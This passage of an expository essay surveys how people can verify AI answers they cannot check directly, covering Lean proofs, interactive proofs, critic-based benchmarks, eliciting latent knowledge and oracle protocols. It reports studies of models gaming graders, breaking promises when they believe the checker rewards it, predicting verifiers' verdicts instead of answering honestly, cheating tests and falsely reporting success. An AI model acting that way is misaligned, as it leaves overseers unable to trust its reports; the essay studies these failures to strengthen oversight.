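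Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed a valid proof of a wrongly stated claim. The intended claim was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick depends on how Lean subtracts natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Since none of them is negative, Lean gives 3 − 5 the value 0. Suppose someone wants to state that two primes *p* and *q* add up to *n*, and writes

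(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic, this means that *p* + *q* equals *n*. In Lean, the condition also holds whenever *p* + *q* is smaller than *n*, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0, so the condition holds even though 3 + 3 is not 20.

Karazoupis used a truncated subtraction of this kind, and all six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it is valid for the statement as written. Karazoupis then tested the pair with exact arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the correct sum for only one of them, 6. Someone who doesn't know how Lean subtracts could easily miss the mistake, but could still find it by trying the statement on a few numbers, since the case of 20 is obviously wrong.

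The exact wording also matters for genuine results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that an initially smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, a narrower result than the original announcement suggested. Those statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so proving them doesn't by itself settle what happens without one. Lean can confirm the proof, but a reader needs to know what C and D say to understand what has been proved.

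In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, and it may change the argument to get it accepted. Such a change doesn't undermine the theorem, because any valid proof of the right statement establishes it. But a mathematician who wants to build on the written argument cannot rely on Lean's acceptance of a different one.

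Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a person can still check one short statement.

About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but none of the three it later withdrew did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that such code provides important evidence, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first. Five weeks after the release, nobody had done these tests systematically. One basic precaution is to check that the code adds no assumptions of its own and doesn't use the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, can also be faulty. Lean has had a soundness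 bug, an error that can let through an invalid proof.

### Finding a common language by trial and error

A verifier who can check an answer but doesn't know how to ask for it can try one way of asking after another. Juba and Sudan studied the extreme case, in which the two parties share no language. In their example, Bob has an ordinary computer and wants to solve a hard yes-or-no problem. Alice, an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power, is willing to help, but Bob can't phrase the problem in her language or understand her reply.

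Alice counts as helpful if some efficient program could get the right answers from her, whatever messages she had received before. Bob has to find such a program, called an interpreter. He proceeds as follows:

1. He goes through all possible programs in order, treating each as a possible interpreter and giving it a limited amount of time.
2. He uses the program to ask Alice for an interactive proof that the answer is yes, and then for one that the answer is no.
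3. If a proof passes his checks, he accepts that answer and stops.
4. Otherwise, he moves on to the next program. He returns to earlier ones later and gives them more time.

A wrong interpreter will usually produce nonsense, which fails the checks. Even if it produces something that looks sensible, it is very unlikely to convince Bob of a false answer, because an interactive proof is sound whatever the prover says. Bob therefore doesn't have to establish whether he has understood Alice correctly. Because he tests many interpreters, he repeats each proof often enough to keep the total risk of accepting a false answer small.

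Juba and Sudan prove that Bob can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, if Alice is helpful for the hardest problems in that class. They also prove that no method lets Bob solve problems outside PSPACE if Alice might speak any language. Bob can therefore learn as much from a helpful stranger he doesn't understand as from someone he understands but doesn't trust.

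Bob faces the same limits with a helpful Alice as with a liar, because he can't distinguish a liar from a helpful Alice whose language he hasn't found. A helpful Alice may give true answers only to messages in her own language and respond arbitrarily to everything else, so when Bob tries the wrong language, her responses might happen to look like a convincing false answer. He needs a check that catches such answers, and that check would also catch a deliberate liar. Their exchange is therefore an interactive proof, so the problem must be in PSPACE.

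Because Bob and Alice share no language, Bob may have to try a number of programs that grows exponentially with the length of the shortest interpreter that works. To show that he can't avoid this, Juba and Sudan describe an Alice who responds only to messages that begin with a secret password. A password of 10 binary digits has 1,024 possibilities, and one of 40 has about a trillion. Alice ignores every wrong attempt, so Bob never learns whether he is getting closer. The argument assumes that Bob can't solve the problem quickly by himself, because if he could, he wouldn't need Alice. A third party who knew both languages could spare him the search by giving him the interpreter.

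*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) extends the result to goals other than solving a problem. Under some technical conditions, Bob can reach a goal without a shared language if and only if he can verify from what he observes that he has reached it. A computer could learn to operate an unfamiliar printer this way if it can observe whether the right page comes out. In another example, Alice tosses a coin and never gives any sign of how it landed, and Bob tries to guess the result. He will be wrong at least half the time, and further conversation can't help, because nothing he observes depends on the coin.

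### Letting critics find the questions

A person doesn't have time to try every question, but another AI could suggest a good one. Marro and colleagues use this idea to compare models on problems that people can no longer grade themselves. In their method, *critique-resilient benchmarking*, an answer stands if no critic can refute it convincingly. This resembles the follow-up question that Stephens-Davidowitz proposed for the genie.

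The method relies on the fact that checking one alleged error in a long proof is easier than confirming the whole proof. A critic has to provide a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow, that demonstrates an error and that a person can check using only a short excerpt of the answer. The answer passes if no critic produces an objection that the verifier can confirm within a fixed budget. Critics may also object that an answer is too obscure to check, so a true answer can fail if it leaves out too much.

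Marro and colleagues tried the method with eight models on university-level mathematics:

1. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics.
2. The other models looked for faults in the question and its answer. A single valid objection was enough to remove the question, though the author could try again up to five times.
3. The other models answered the remaining questions, and each question's author either accepted their answers or criticised them.
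4. The author and the answerer could debate a criticism before the remaining models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, people decided.

The authors accepted 1,201 answers and criticised 618. The model judges unanimously upheld 566 of the criticisms and left 44 to people. Over the whole project, including trial runs, people settled 186 disputes in about 90 hours, roughly half an hour each. These people all had a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and could use any tools they liked.

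Even a weak model could judge most criticisms. Marro and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a much stronger reference model, GPT-5.4. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on criticisms agreed with GPT-5.4's 95.3% of the time. They conclude that a verifier can recognise an error in someone else's solution without being able to solve the problem itself. Part of the agreement may have come from the mix of cases, since a judge who upheld every criticism would also have been right most of the time. In one published example, GPT-3.5 voted to reject a criticism while explaining that it was valid.

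A valid objection proves that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain errors that these critics missed or that this verifier couldn't confirm within the budget. To measure some of these errors, Marro and colleagues looked for surviving answers to the same question that contradicted each other. GPT-5.4 classified 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as incompatible, and at least one answer in each incompatible pair must be false.

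The contradictions mostly involved weak models. They appeared in 14% to 18% of the pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but in at most 0.4% of the pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will miss fewer errors as models improve. However, the comparison varies the models that answer, not the critics, and the strongest models may have made fewer mistakes for the critics to miss. The test also can't detect cases where two models give the same wrong answer.

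Surviving criticism wouldn't raise the evidence value in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, because criticism counts as an evidence check only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false answer. Nobody has established that minimum for these critics. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives today's critics may fail against stronger ones, and suggest retesting the same questions as better critics become available.

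## Why checked answers do not vouch for unchecked ones

When the verifier has no way to check an answer, people tend to rely on the AI's past record. Suppose the organiser has asked the AI 1,000 questions over a year. Records were available to check 300 of the answers, and all 300 were right. It seems reasonable to believe the other 700 as well.

The organiser checked only the 300 answers, out of 1,000, for which a record happened to exist. The other 700 could all be wrong without affecting any of those checks. Checking 300 answers picked at random would have given better evidence about the rest. If ten of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a random 300 would miss all ten less than 3% of the time.

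To extend a good record to unchecked answers, the verifier needs two conditions to hold:

- The checked questions are a fair sample of all the questions.
- The AI answers checked and unchecked questions in the same way, either because it cannot tell them apart or because the difference doesn't matter to it.

The first condition often fails because the reason a question can't be checked may also affect how the AI answers it. If no record contains the answer, for example, the AI may need a long chain of inference instead of a look-up. The second can fail even for a random sample, if the AI knows in advance which answers the organiser will check. The organiser can prevent this by drawing the sample after the AI has answered, as in random audits. That works for answers that take a lot of work to check, but no sample of checked answers can include one that nobody can check.

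Training can make the answers people can check less representative of the rest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model on human approval concentrates its errors among those reviewers miss. Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors and reviewers notice 80. If training removes only those 80, reviewers will find nothing wrong with work that still contains 20 errors. Continuing to train the model on cases from actual use can help it adapt to new conditions, but someone still has to judge its answers correctly.

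Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a model whose behavior depended heavily on what it believed about the checker. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a task.

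The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment tested promises rather than factual answers, and o3 is an old model. Still, someone who saw the late version only with documents describing an honesty-rewarding grader would have badly misjudged how often it broke its promise when they described a grader that rewarded finishing.

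### Reporting a belief or predicting a verdict

An AI can get every checkable question right without reporting what it believes, by predicting what the verifier would conclude and giving that as its answer.

Suppose the room's fire licence allows only 80 people, but the venue's brochure says 200. The AI has read both documents, and the organiser has only the brochure. If the organiser asks whether 200 people may use the room, an AI that reports its beliefs will say no, while an AI that predicts the organiser's verdict will say yes. Both methods produce the same reply whenever the AI knows the answer and the organiser would reach the right verdict.

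A record of correct answers therefore can't show which method the AI uses. Someone who initially thinks the two methods equally likely should still think so after any number of correct answers. Asking the AI whether it is honest doesn't help either. In a dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an AI that gives the most believable answer assures its questioner that it is completely honest.

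*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem through the example of an AI that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that a disaster looks fine on screen. The AI's predictions may depend on knowing about the tampering, and people need a way to get it to tell them about it.

### A theorem about training for honesty

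In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this problem mathematically. They describe the world as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A variable is *latent* if the people asking about it cannot observe it. The fire licence is latent for the organiser, so the organiser cannot base a reward directly on what it allows.

They define two properties of an answer:

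- It is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value.
- It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable, given what the AI observes.

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest mistake for lack of information. A referee whose linesmen are always right will also make honest mistakes if he has a false picture of the world, such as believing that someone has bribed them.

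Honest and truthful answers coincide when the AI's observations settle the answer with certainty and its model of the world is accurate enough to use them. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that an AI that performs almost perfectly under all changes in its environment must have an almost correct model of that environment. Once the error in the AI's probabilities is below one half, it must assign the true answer the highest probability.

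Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the AI is uncertain. A referee who wants to be right as often as possible should always give their best guess if a flawless video review later checks every call. Human verifiers, unlike the video review, make mistakes. The table compares an honest AI with one that predicts the verifier's verdicts. It assumes that both AIs know every answer and that the verifier misjudges either none or 3% of the answers.

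| Verifier's mistakes in training | Honest AI's score | Verdict-predicting AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 3%, at random | 97% | 97% |
| 3%, in a pattern the AI can learn | 97% | 100% |

The last row illustrates one of the paper's theorems. If the verifier makes learnable mistakes in training, every AI that maximises its reward will predict the verifier's verdicts instead of answering honestly. For instance, an organiser who always overlooks sessions that run past midnight will reward an AI for overlooking them too.

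The main impossibility theorem concerns the first row, where the verifier makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An AI that gives the true answer and one that gives the answer the verifier would accept then earn the same reward on every training question. Their answers differ only on questions that training did not cover. If the training method may produce any AI that does perfectly in training, it may produce the second kind.

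### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies only if the training method is what Friedl and colleagues call *indifferent* between an honest AI and a verdict-predicting one, meaning that, for all its developers know, it could produce either. They omit this condition from the paper's abstract, where they state that no method based only on behavioural feedback is certain to produce an honest AI. The theorem also gives no probability for the bad outcome. It would hold whether a method produced a verdict-predicting AI once in a million attempts or every time.

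Real training methods tend to find simple solutions before complicated ones. If reporting a belief is simpler than working out what a person would conclude, training might favour honesty, but working out the person's conclusion could be the simpler task. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward AIs whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that an AI that predicts people's verdicts gives more predictable answers. Such an AI could get round this by using its knowledge as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible. Where predicting people is much simpler than honest reporting, this trick is also simpler than honest reporting.

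Experiments have given mixed results on whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Some earlier studies found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, but *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get true answers from a model without correct labels for the task. A detector trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger did surprisingly well at spotting malicious computer commands. With the larger of two models, it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time.

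The same study also found failures that a user would not notice. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The models were from the old Llama 3.1 family. The researchers could measure these failures only because they had the right answers.

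In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) reason that if an AI is going to predict an evaluator's verdict, people should describe a reliable evaluator to it. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator's flaws, then describe a better evaluator when the AI is in use.

In one experiment, a small model judged whether a user's one-digit addition was right, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. It accepted 47.9% of the wrong answers without labels, and 21.6% with labels and a description of a strict evaluator not seen in training. The method worked in six of nine training runs. It requires people to know the evaluator's flaws well enough to describe them, and to trust the AI's extrapolation from flawed evaluators to a flawless one.

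Feedback based on the truth can also teach the wrong lesson when the AI is mistaken. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit when they had given a false answer, to make them more open about hidden objectives. On hard questions that a model consistently got wrong, judging its admissions against the correct answers largely removed this benefit. Judging them against what the model believed restored much of it, but that requires trainers to know what the model believes.

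Friedl and colleagues suggest studying an AI's internal workings, which would give developers information that its answers don't. People can also make more questions checkable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from where they had calculated. Once someone can check the answer to a question, a theorem about what an AI might say when nobody can check no longer matters for that question.

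The theorem doesn't affect soundness either. In the coin test with the two-coloured sheet, the verifier has evidence for the particular claim and doesn't have to extrapolate from other answers.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Unchecked answers would be safe to believe if an AI never said anything false and people knew this. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such an AI would be unable to solve some problems that people can. They use three strict definitions:

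- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can have all three properties. The main example is the task of deciding whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. Let *A* be an AI that does this task, and suppose for now that it always replies and never changes its answer. Now write a program, *G*, that does the following:

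1. Ask *A* whether *G* always finishes.
2. If *A* says yes, run forever.
3. If *A* gives any other answer, stop.

If *A* said yes, *G* would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate *A* therefore never says yes, so *G* always stops. Saying no would also be false, which leaves "don't know" as the only accurate answer. But anyone who trusts *A* can follow this argument and conclude that *G* always stops, which solves a problem that *A* cannot solve.

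The full proof also covers an *A* that gives random answers or sometimes never replies. In that version, *G* receives a written record of *A*'s steps instead of running *A*. Checking the record always takes finite time, so *G* cannot get stuck waiting for an answer.

The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently expressive and consistent system of mathematics leaves some true statements unprovable. John Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's result to argue that human minds can do things no machine can. Critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by explicitly assuming trust, so their claim covers only systems that people trust.

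The person concludes that *G* finishes by assuming that *A* is accurate. Without that assumption, they have shown only that *G* finishes *if* *A* is accurate, which *A* might be able to work out too. A second AI that made the same assumption could also solve the problem, so the gap is between a system and any outsider who trusts it, whether that outsider is a person or a machine. Giving *A* the extra assumption doesn't close the gap, because it produces a new system, for which someone can write a new *G*.

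This kind of trust may be unjustified. If *A* wrongly says yes, people who trust it will "prove" that *G* stops when it actually runs forever. Such trust is also much stronger than the confidence a verifier gets from passed checks. An organiser who accepts a schedule at a 5% risk of error has not assumed that the AI never makes a false claim about anything.

Allowing some error doesn't remove the conflict. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always replies, though it may abstain, and whose stated probabilities are within 25 percentage points of the true ones. For such a system, there is a program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, but on which the system always abstains. In another version of the argument, with a time limit of a trillion steps, anyone who trusts *A* can quickly prove that a certain program won't finish in time, while *A* needs almost a trillion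 steps to give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could fail on these specially constructed programs and still solve a vast number of useful problems. A verifier also loses little when *A* abstains on *G*, since anyone who trusts *A* can work out the answer without asking it.

### What an AI that can abstain can guarantee

An AI that answers "don't know" to every question is never wrong, but it is useless. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) study how useful an AI can be without ever being wrong. In one of their examples, a patient needs a fixed total dose of a drug in the shortest time, and two treatments can deliver it. If one treatment delivers the drug faster, the solution is to use only that one. If the rates are equal, any mixture is equally good.

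The AI receives each rate as a computer program that calculates the number to as many digits as requested. Many programs produce the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… are the same number. Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI can always be right on certain collections of problems if each problem comes with one fixed program. But an AI that must answer whatever program it receives will be wrong infinitely often. They call this the *consistent reasoning paradox*, because people expect the same answer to a problem however it is worded.

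This can happen with near ties. A recipe can include the AI's own code, much as *G* consults *A*. The recipe makes the two rates agree digit by digit until the AI has chosen a treatment, and then makes the other treatment slightly faster. Such a question can be written in the programming language MATLAB with at most about 3,300 characters beyond the AI's own code.

Allowing the AI to abstain solves the problem. For the two treatments, a simple procedure is enough:

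1. The user sets a time limit.
2. The AI calculates more and more digits of both rates.
3. If the digits show that one rate is higher, the AI recommends that treatment and gives the digits as proof.
4. If time runs out first, the AI says "I don't know".

This AI is never wrong, and with enough time it answers every question that has a single solution. It never answers when the rates are equal, because the next digit could always differ. "I don't know" therefore means only that the time ran out. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the time limit is necessary, since no program can always work out which of these questions it would eventually answer.

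They also prove that if a checker that tosses coins is right more than half the time on every question in a collection, it can be turned into one that is always right on that collection. So where no checker can always be right, no coin-tossing checker can be right more than half the time on every question. In principle, the new checker can go through the possible coin tosses until more than half, by probability, lead to the same verdict. In a talk announced by DAMTP (2026), Cambridge University's department of applied mathematics, Anders Hansen, one of the researchers, applies this result to argue that a superintelligent AI that is "pretty sure" could rewrite itself to be certain.

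"More than half the time" has to hold for each question separately, including questions designed to defeat the checker. The result doesn't prevent an AI from being right about 95% of the questions people actually ask. The errors in the treatment example are also harmless, because if the two rates agree to a thousand digits, choosing the slower treatment makes no measurable difference.

The AI in this example doesn't need a good record, because it gives a proof with each answer. Most AI systems can't do that for most questions, and a verifier who relies on them to abstain is again extrapolating from checked answers to unchecked ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, where the right response was to say the task couldn't be done. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The testers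 could tell those reports were false because they already knew the tasks were impossible.

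## Questioning one AI when the answer depends on human judgement

Some claims have no proof that a computer could check, because they depend partly on human judgement. Suppose the conference organiser has 1,000 written comments from last year's visitors, and an AI claims that most are favourable. A program can count the comments, but a person has to decide whether a comment like "better than the food" is favourable, and the organiser doesn't have time to read them all.

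In complexity theory, a person whose judgement the answer depends on is an *oracle*, a source that anyone can ask for answers but nobody can inspect. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. A proof protocol *relativises* if it still works when the computation being checked consults an oracle. Shamir's protocol for PSPACE, which is the basis of the strongest results about questioning a single prover, does not relativise.

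### Why the classical protocols stall

Shamir's protocol turns the whole computation into algebra. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* × *y*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The result is a polynomial, which also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. The arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10,006, where counting starts again at 0 after 10,006.

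The extra numbers make errors easy to find. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points. So if an AI presents a wrong polynomial of that degree, checking it at one random point in this field will show that it is wrong at least 99.9% of the time, however small the original error was.

To use this method on the comments, the organiser would have to ask a person about points in the field. Ten binary digits are enough to number the comments, but the protocol would require judging a comment whose "digits" were numbers like 37 and 5,204, and no such comment exists. The organiser could define an answer there with a formula that fits all the real answers, but the formula combines all 1,000 judgements, so someone would have to make them first.

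For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, as Chen, Kalai and Xi report in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). This is a rule of thumb for cases where people do the judging, and the algebra still works if a program can do all of it.

### A result that depends on every judgement

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no other protocol can solve the problem for every computation. Their proof uses a *random oracle*, which answers each new question yes or no as if by tossing a coin and repeats its answer if asked again. Their example centers on a computation that reports whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so changing any one answer changes the result.

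Suppose the AI claims that the number of favourable comments is even, and the organiser has time to check 29 of the 1,000. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the person's verdict on one randomly chosen comment, so that the number is even in one and odd in the other. In the odd world, a dishonest AI can send the same messages that an honest AI would send in the even one. The organiser can tell the worlds apart only by checking that comment, and the chance that the 29 checks include it is 2.9%. An organiser who always accepts a true claim will therefore accept this false one at least 97.1% of the time. Lowering that error rate to 5% would take 950 checks.

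The general theorem covers computations that take *t* steps. Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle must grow in proportion to *t*, so the verifier saves at most a constant factor. Allowing longer conversations or assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't change this.

The theorem rules out a protocol that works for every oracle and every computation, but not protocols that assume something about the oracle or the computation. It also doesn't show that human judgements are as hard to check as a random oracle's answers. People's verdicts on similar comments tend to be similar, whereas a random oracle's answers are independent of one another.

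### Results that survive some false judgements

Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers cannot change its output.

The organiser can get this kind of protection for the claim about the comments. Suppose the organiser asks the AI to list its verdict on each of the 1,000 comments, and will consider the claim only if the list marks at least 600 as favourable. If no more than 500 really are, at least 100 of the verdicts are false. Checking a comment picked at random exposes a false verdict with probability at least 1/10, so the list passes 29 random checks with probability at most 0.9^29, or 4.7%. A million comments would need the same number of checks, because the number depends only on the share of false verdicts.

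The AI's list saves the organiser a lot of reading. Without it, the organiser would have to judge a random sample of more than 200 comments to tell 60% from 50% with a 5% risk of error either way. With the list, the organiser can reject the claim after finding a single wrong verdict. However, this method cannot confirm a close result, because an honest AI that finds 550 favourable comments cannot meet the requirement.

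The figure of 29 assumes that the person checks perfectly, so the allowances for human error in evidence checks apply here too. In the theory, an honest prover can consult the oracle as often as it likes. But asking a person about all 1,000 comments would save no work, so in practice the AI would have to predict the person's verdicts. An AI that predicts 99% of them correctly would pass all 29 checks only 75% of the time, so one failed check should not be final.

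It is usually a problem when an AI predicts people's verdicts instead of reporting its beliefs, but here the claim is about people's verdicts. The guarantee therefore covers only what the person would say. If the person always misses sarcasm, an honest AI's list will miss it too.

### Lists too long to read

An AI can send a list of 1,000 verdicts for the organiser's computer to count, but Chen and colleagues designed their protocols for computations with far more judgements and much more complicated rules for combining them. Later questions can also depend on earlier answers. For example, if a reader finds a comment ambiguous, the rule might call for a follow-up question.

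Their protocol for this case runs as follows:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle, together with its answer.
2. For each level of questions, the AI sends the verifier a *checksum*, a summary that commits it to one version of the record.
3. The AI gives a *proof of proximity* that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result and match the checksums. This is an interactive proof in which the verifier needs to see only a few entries of a long record.
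4. The AI supplies those entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle, here a person, and rejects the claim if any answer differs.
5. The AI must also show that it asked the right questions. Working back one level at a time, it gives further proofs of proximity that the questions it has supplied follow from the earlier answers, and the verifier spot-checks more entries each time.
6. The questions at the first level don't depend on any judgement, so an ordinary interactive proof is enough for them.

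A proof of proximity guarantees less than an ordinary proof. It shows only that the record is close to one that would make the claim true, differing from it in at most a small share of entries. This is enough because the claim is robust. If it is false, changing a share ε of the true answers would not make it true, so the true record is not close to any record that supports the claim. The proof of proximity will then almost certainly fail as long as the AI supplies true entries, which the spot checks and the proofs about the questions force it to do.

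The checksums commit the AI to one set of first-level answers. Several slightly different sets may be close to the truth, and they may lead to different follow-up questions. Without the commitment, the AI could cheat more subtly by waiting to see which entries the verifier wanted and then choosing the set that suited it.

A small example shows how a checksum can prevent this. Suppose the true record is the ratings 3, 5, 2 and 4, and the AI can change at most one of them. It has to send their sum, 14, and the sum after multiplying each rating by its position in the list, 35. Any two different lists it could produce this way differ from each other in at most two places. If their plain sums match, the two differences cancel out, but then the weighted sums can't match, because the positions are different. So only one of the possible lists fits both numbers.

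A checksum must be longer to tolerate more changes. At the length Chen and colleagues suggest, a checksum that tolerates changes to a tenth of 1,000 entries would be about four times as long as the record itself. One that tolerates changes to 0.1% of a million entries would be only about 8% as long as the record, but catching a false record 95% of the time would then take about 3,000 random checks. The formulas describe how the required resources grow in very large computations, and nobody has yet tried the protocols on a real task.

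### Provers with limited computing power

The protocol with checksums is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues get a simpler protocol by assuming that the prover cannot break certain kinds of cryptography. This protocol uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Two texts with the same fingerprint must exist, but finding them should take an impractical amount of computing.

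The AI computes a fingerprint for each entry in its record, then a fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains. It sends that final fingerprint to the verifier and proves that it knows a matching record that leads to the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals each entry, along with the fingerprints that connect it to the final fingerprint, and a person checks the answer. The AI can't change an entry at this stage without finding two texts with the same fingerprint.

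If ε is 10%, this means 20 checks. A record with more than a tenth of its answers false would pass all 20 at most 12% of the time. With 29 checks, it would pass less than 5% of the time, and with 44, less than 1%.

This version is secure only if the AI can't break the hash function. Cryptographers believe that no practical method can break a good hash function, but they have no proof. An AI that knows far more than the verifier might know a method that people haven't found. If so, it could send the final fingerprint, wait for the verifier to choose the entries, and then make up an answer that passes each check.

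### Oracles that are polynomials

Another of their protocols requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, and doesn't need robustness. The argument of Barbara and colleagues doesn't apply to such an oracle, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so nobody can change just one answer.

The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. It proves that these lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks a random point in the field, and the AI gives the value of both polynomials there. The verifier treats the first value as a question and asks the oracle whether the second is the right answer. For 1,000 questions and an oracle of degree 10, a false set of answers could agree with the oracle at most at 10,000 points. In a field with 2^128 elements, the chance of hitting one of them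 is about 3 in 10^35, so one question to the oracle is enough.

But the random point is almost never one of the original questions, so the oracle must answer anywhere in the field. As with Shamir's protocol, a person can't do this, because there is no comment to judge at the other points. The method suits a database better, since someone can extend its entries to a polynomial. The verifier would then have to trust whoever calculates the extended values, because each one can depend on the entire database.

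The table gives the resource requirements that Chen and colleagues prove, leaving out constant factors and most logarithmic ones. *D* is the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, and *d* is the number of levels of questions. The probability of accepting a false claim is at most 1/2^σ in the protocols that are secure against any prover.

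| Protocol | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no follow-up questions | any prover | σ/ε | *D* |
| Robust computation, with follow-up questions | any prover | σ*d*/ε | *dD* |
| Robust computation, using a hash function | provers with limited computing power | 2/ε | a fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 | proportional to the logarithm of the input's length |

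When the oracle is a person, human effort depends mainly on how many judgements the protocol needs. The number of rounds matters less because a computer can exchange most of the messages on the verifier's behalf.

### Whether real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to assume robustness when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. This is a good reason to want tasks to be robust, but many important ones aren't.

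One example is the long legal contract they open with, in which every passage must be correct. If a contract has 1,000 passages and one is faulty, changing the verdict on that passage makes the whole contract look sound. The client would have to check 950 passages at random, without repeats, to find the fault 95% of the time. The same is true of any claim that something contains no errors, including the claim that the conference schedule has no clashes. If the client can accept the weaker claim that no more than a tenth of the passages are faulty, 29 checks are enough.

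A few deliberate mistakes can also change a result that many random ones would not. Suppose 480 of the 1,000 comments are favourable, and the AI claims that a majority are. If people misjudged a tenth of the comments at random, the errors in each direction would mostly cancel out, leaving about 484 that seemed favourable. An AI that chose which verdicts to falsify could produce a majority by changing only 21. So evidence that human errors rarely affect a result doesn't show that the result would withstand deliberate falsification.

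Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against honest mistakes that are independent of each other, as does repeating questions to an AI.

But this kind of redundancy doesn't make the contract robust. With nine readers for each passage, there are 9,000 verdicts. If all nine would call the one faulty passage faulty, the AI has to falsify five of their verdicts to make the contract look sound. That is 0.06% of the total, down from 0.1% with one reader per passage. The client would have to check just over 4,000 verdicts instead of 950. However many people judge each passage, the AI only has to falsify slightly more than half of the verdicts on one passage.

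To be useful, redundancy would have to spread the effect of each fault over many questions, as Freivalds' test does for matrices. The client could ask a reader whether a random half of the contract contains a fault. One faulty passage would affect the answer half the time, but the reader would have to read half the contract to answer one question. Chen and colleagues' open problems include developing a theory of redundancy and finding out which realistic tasks are robust.

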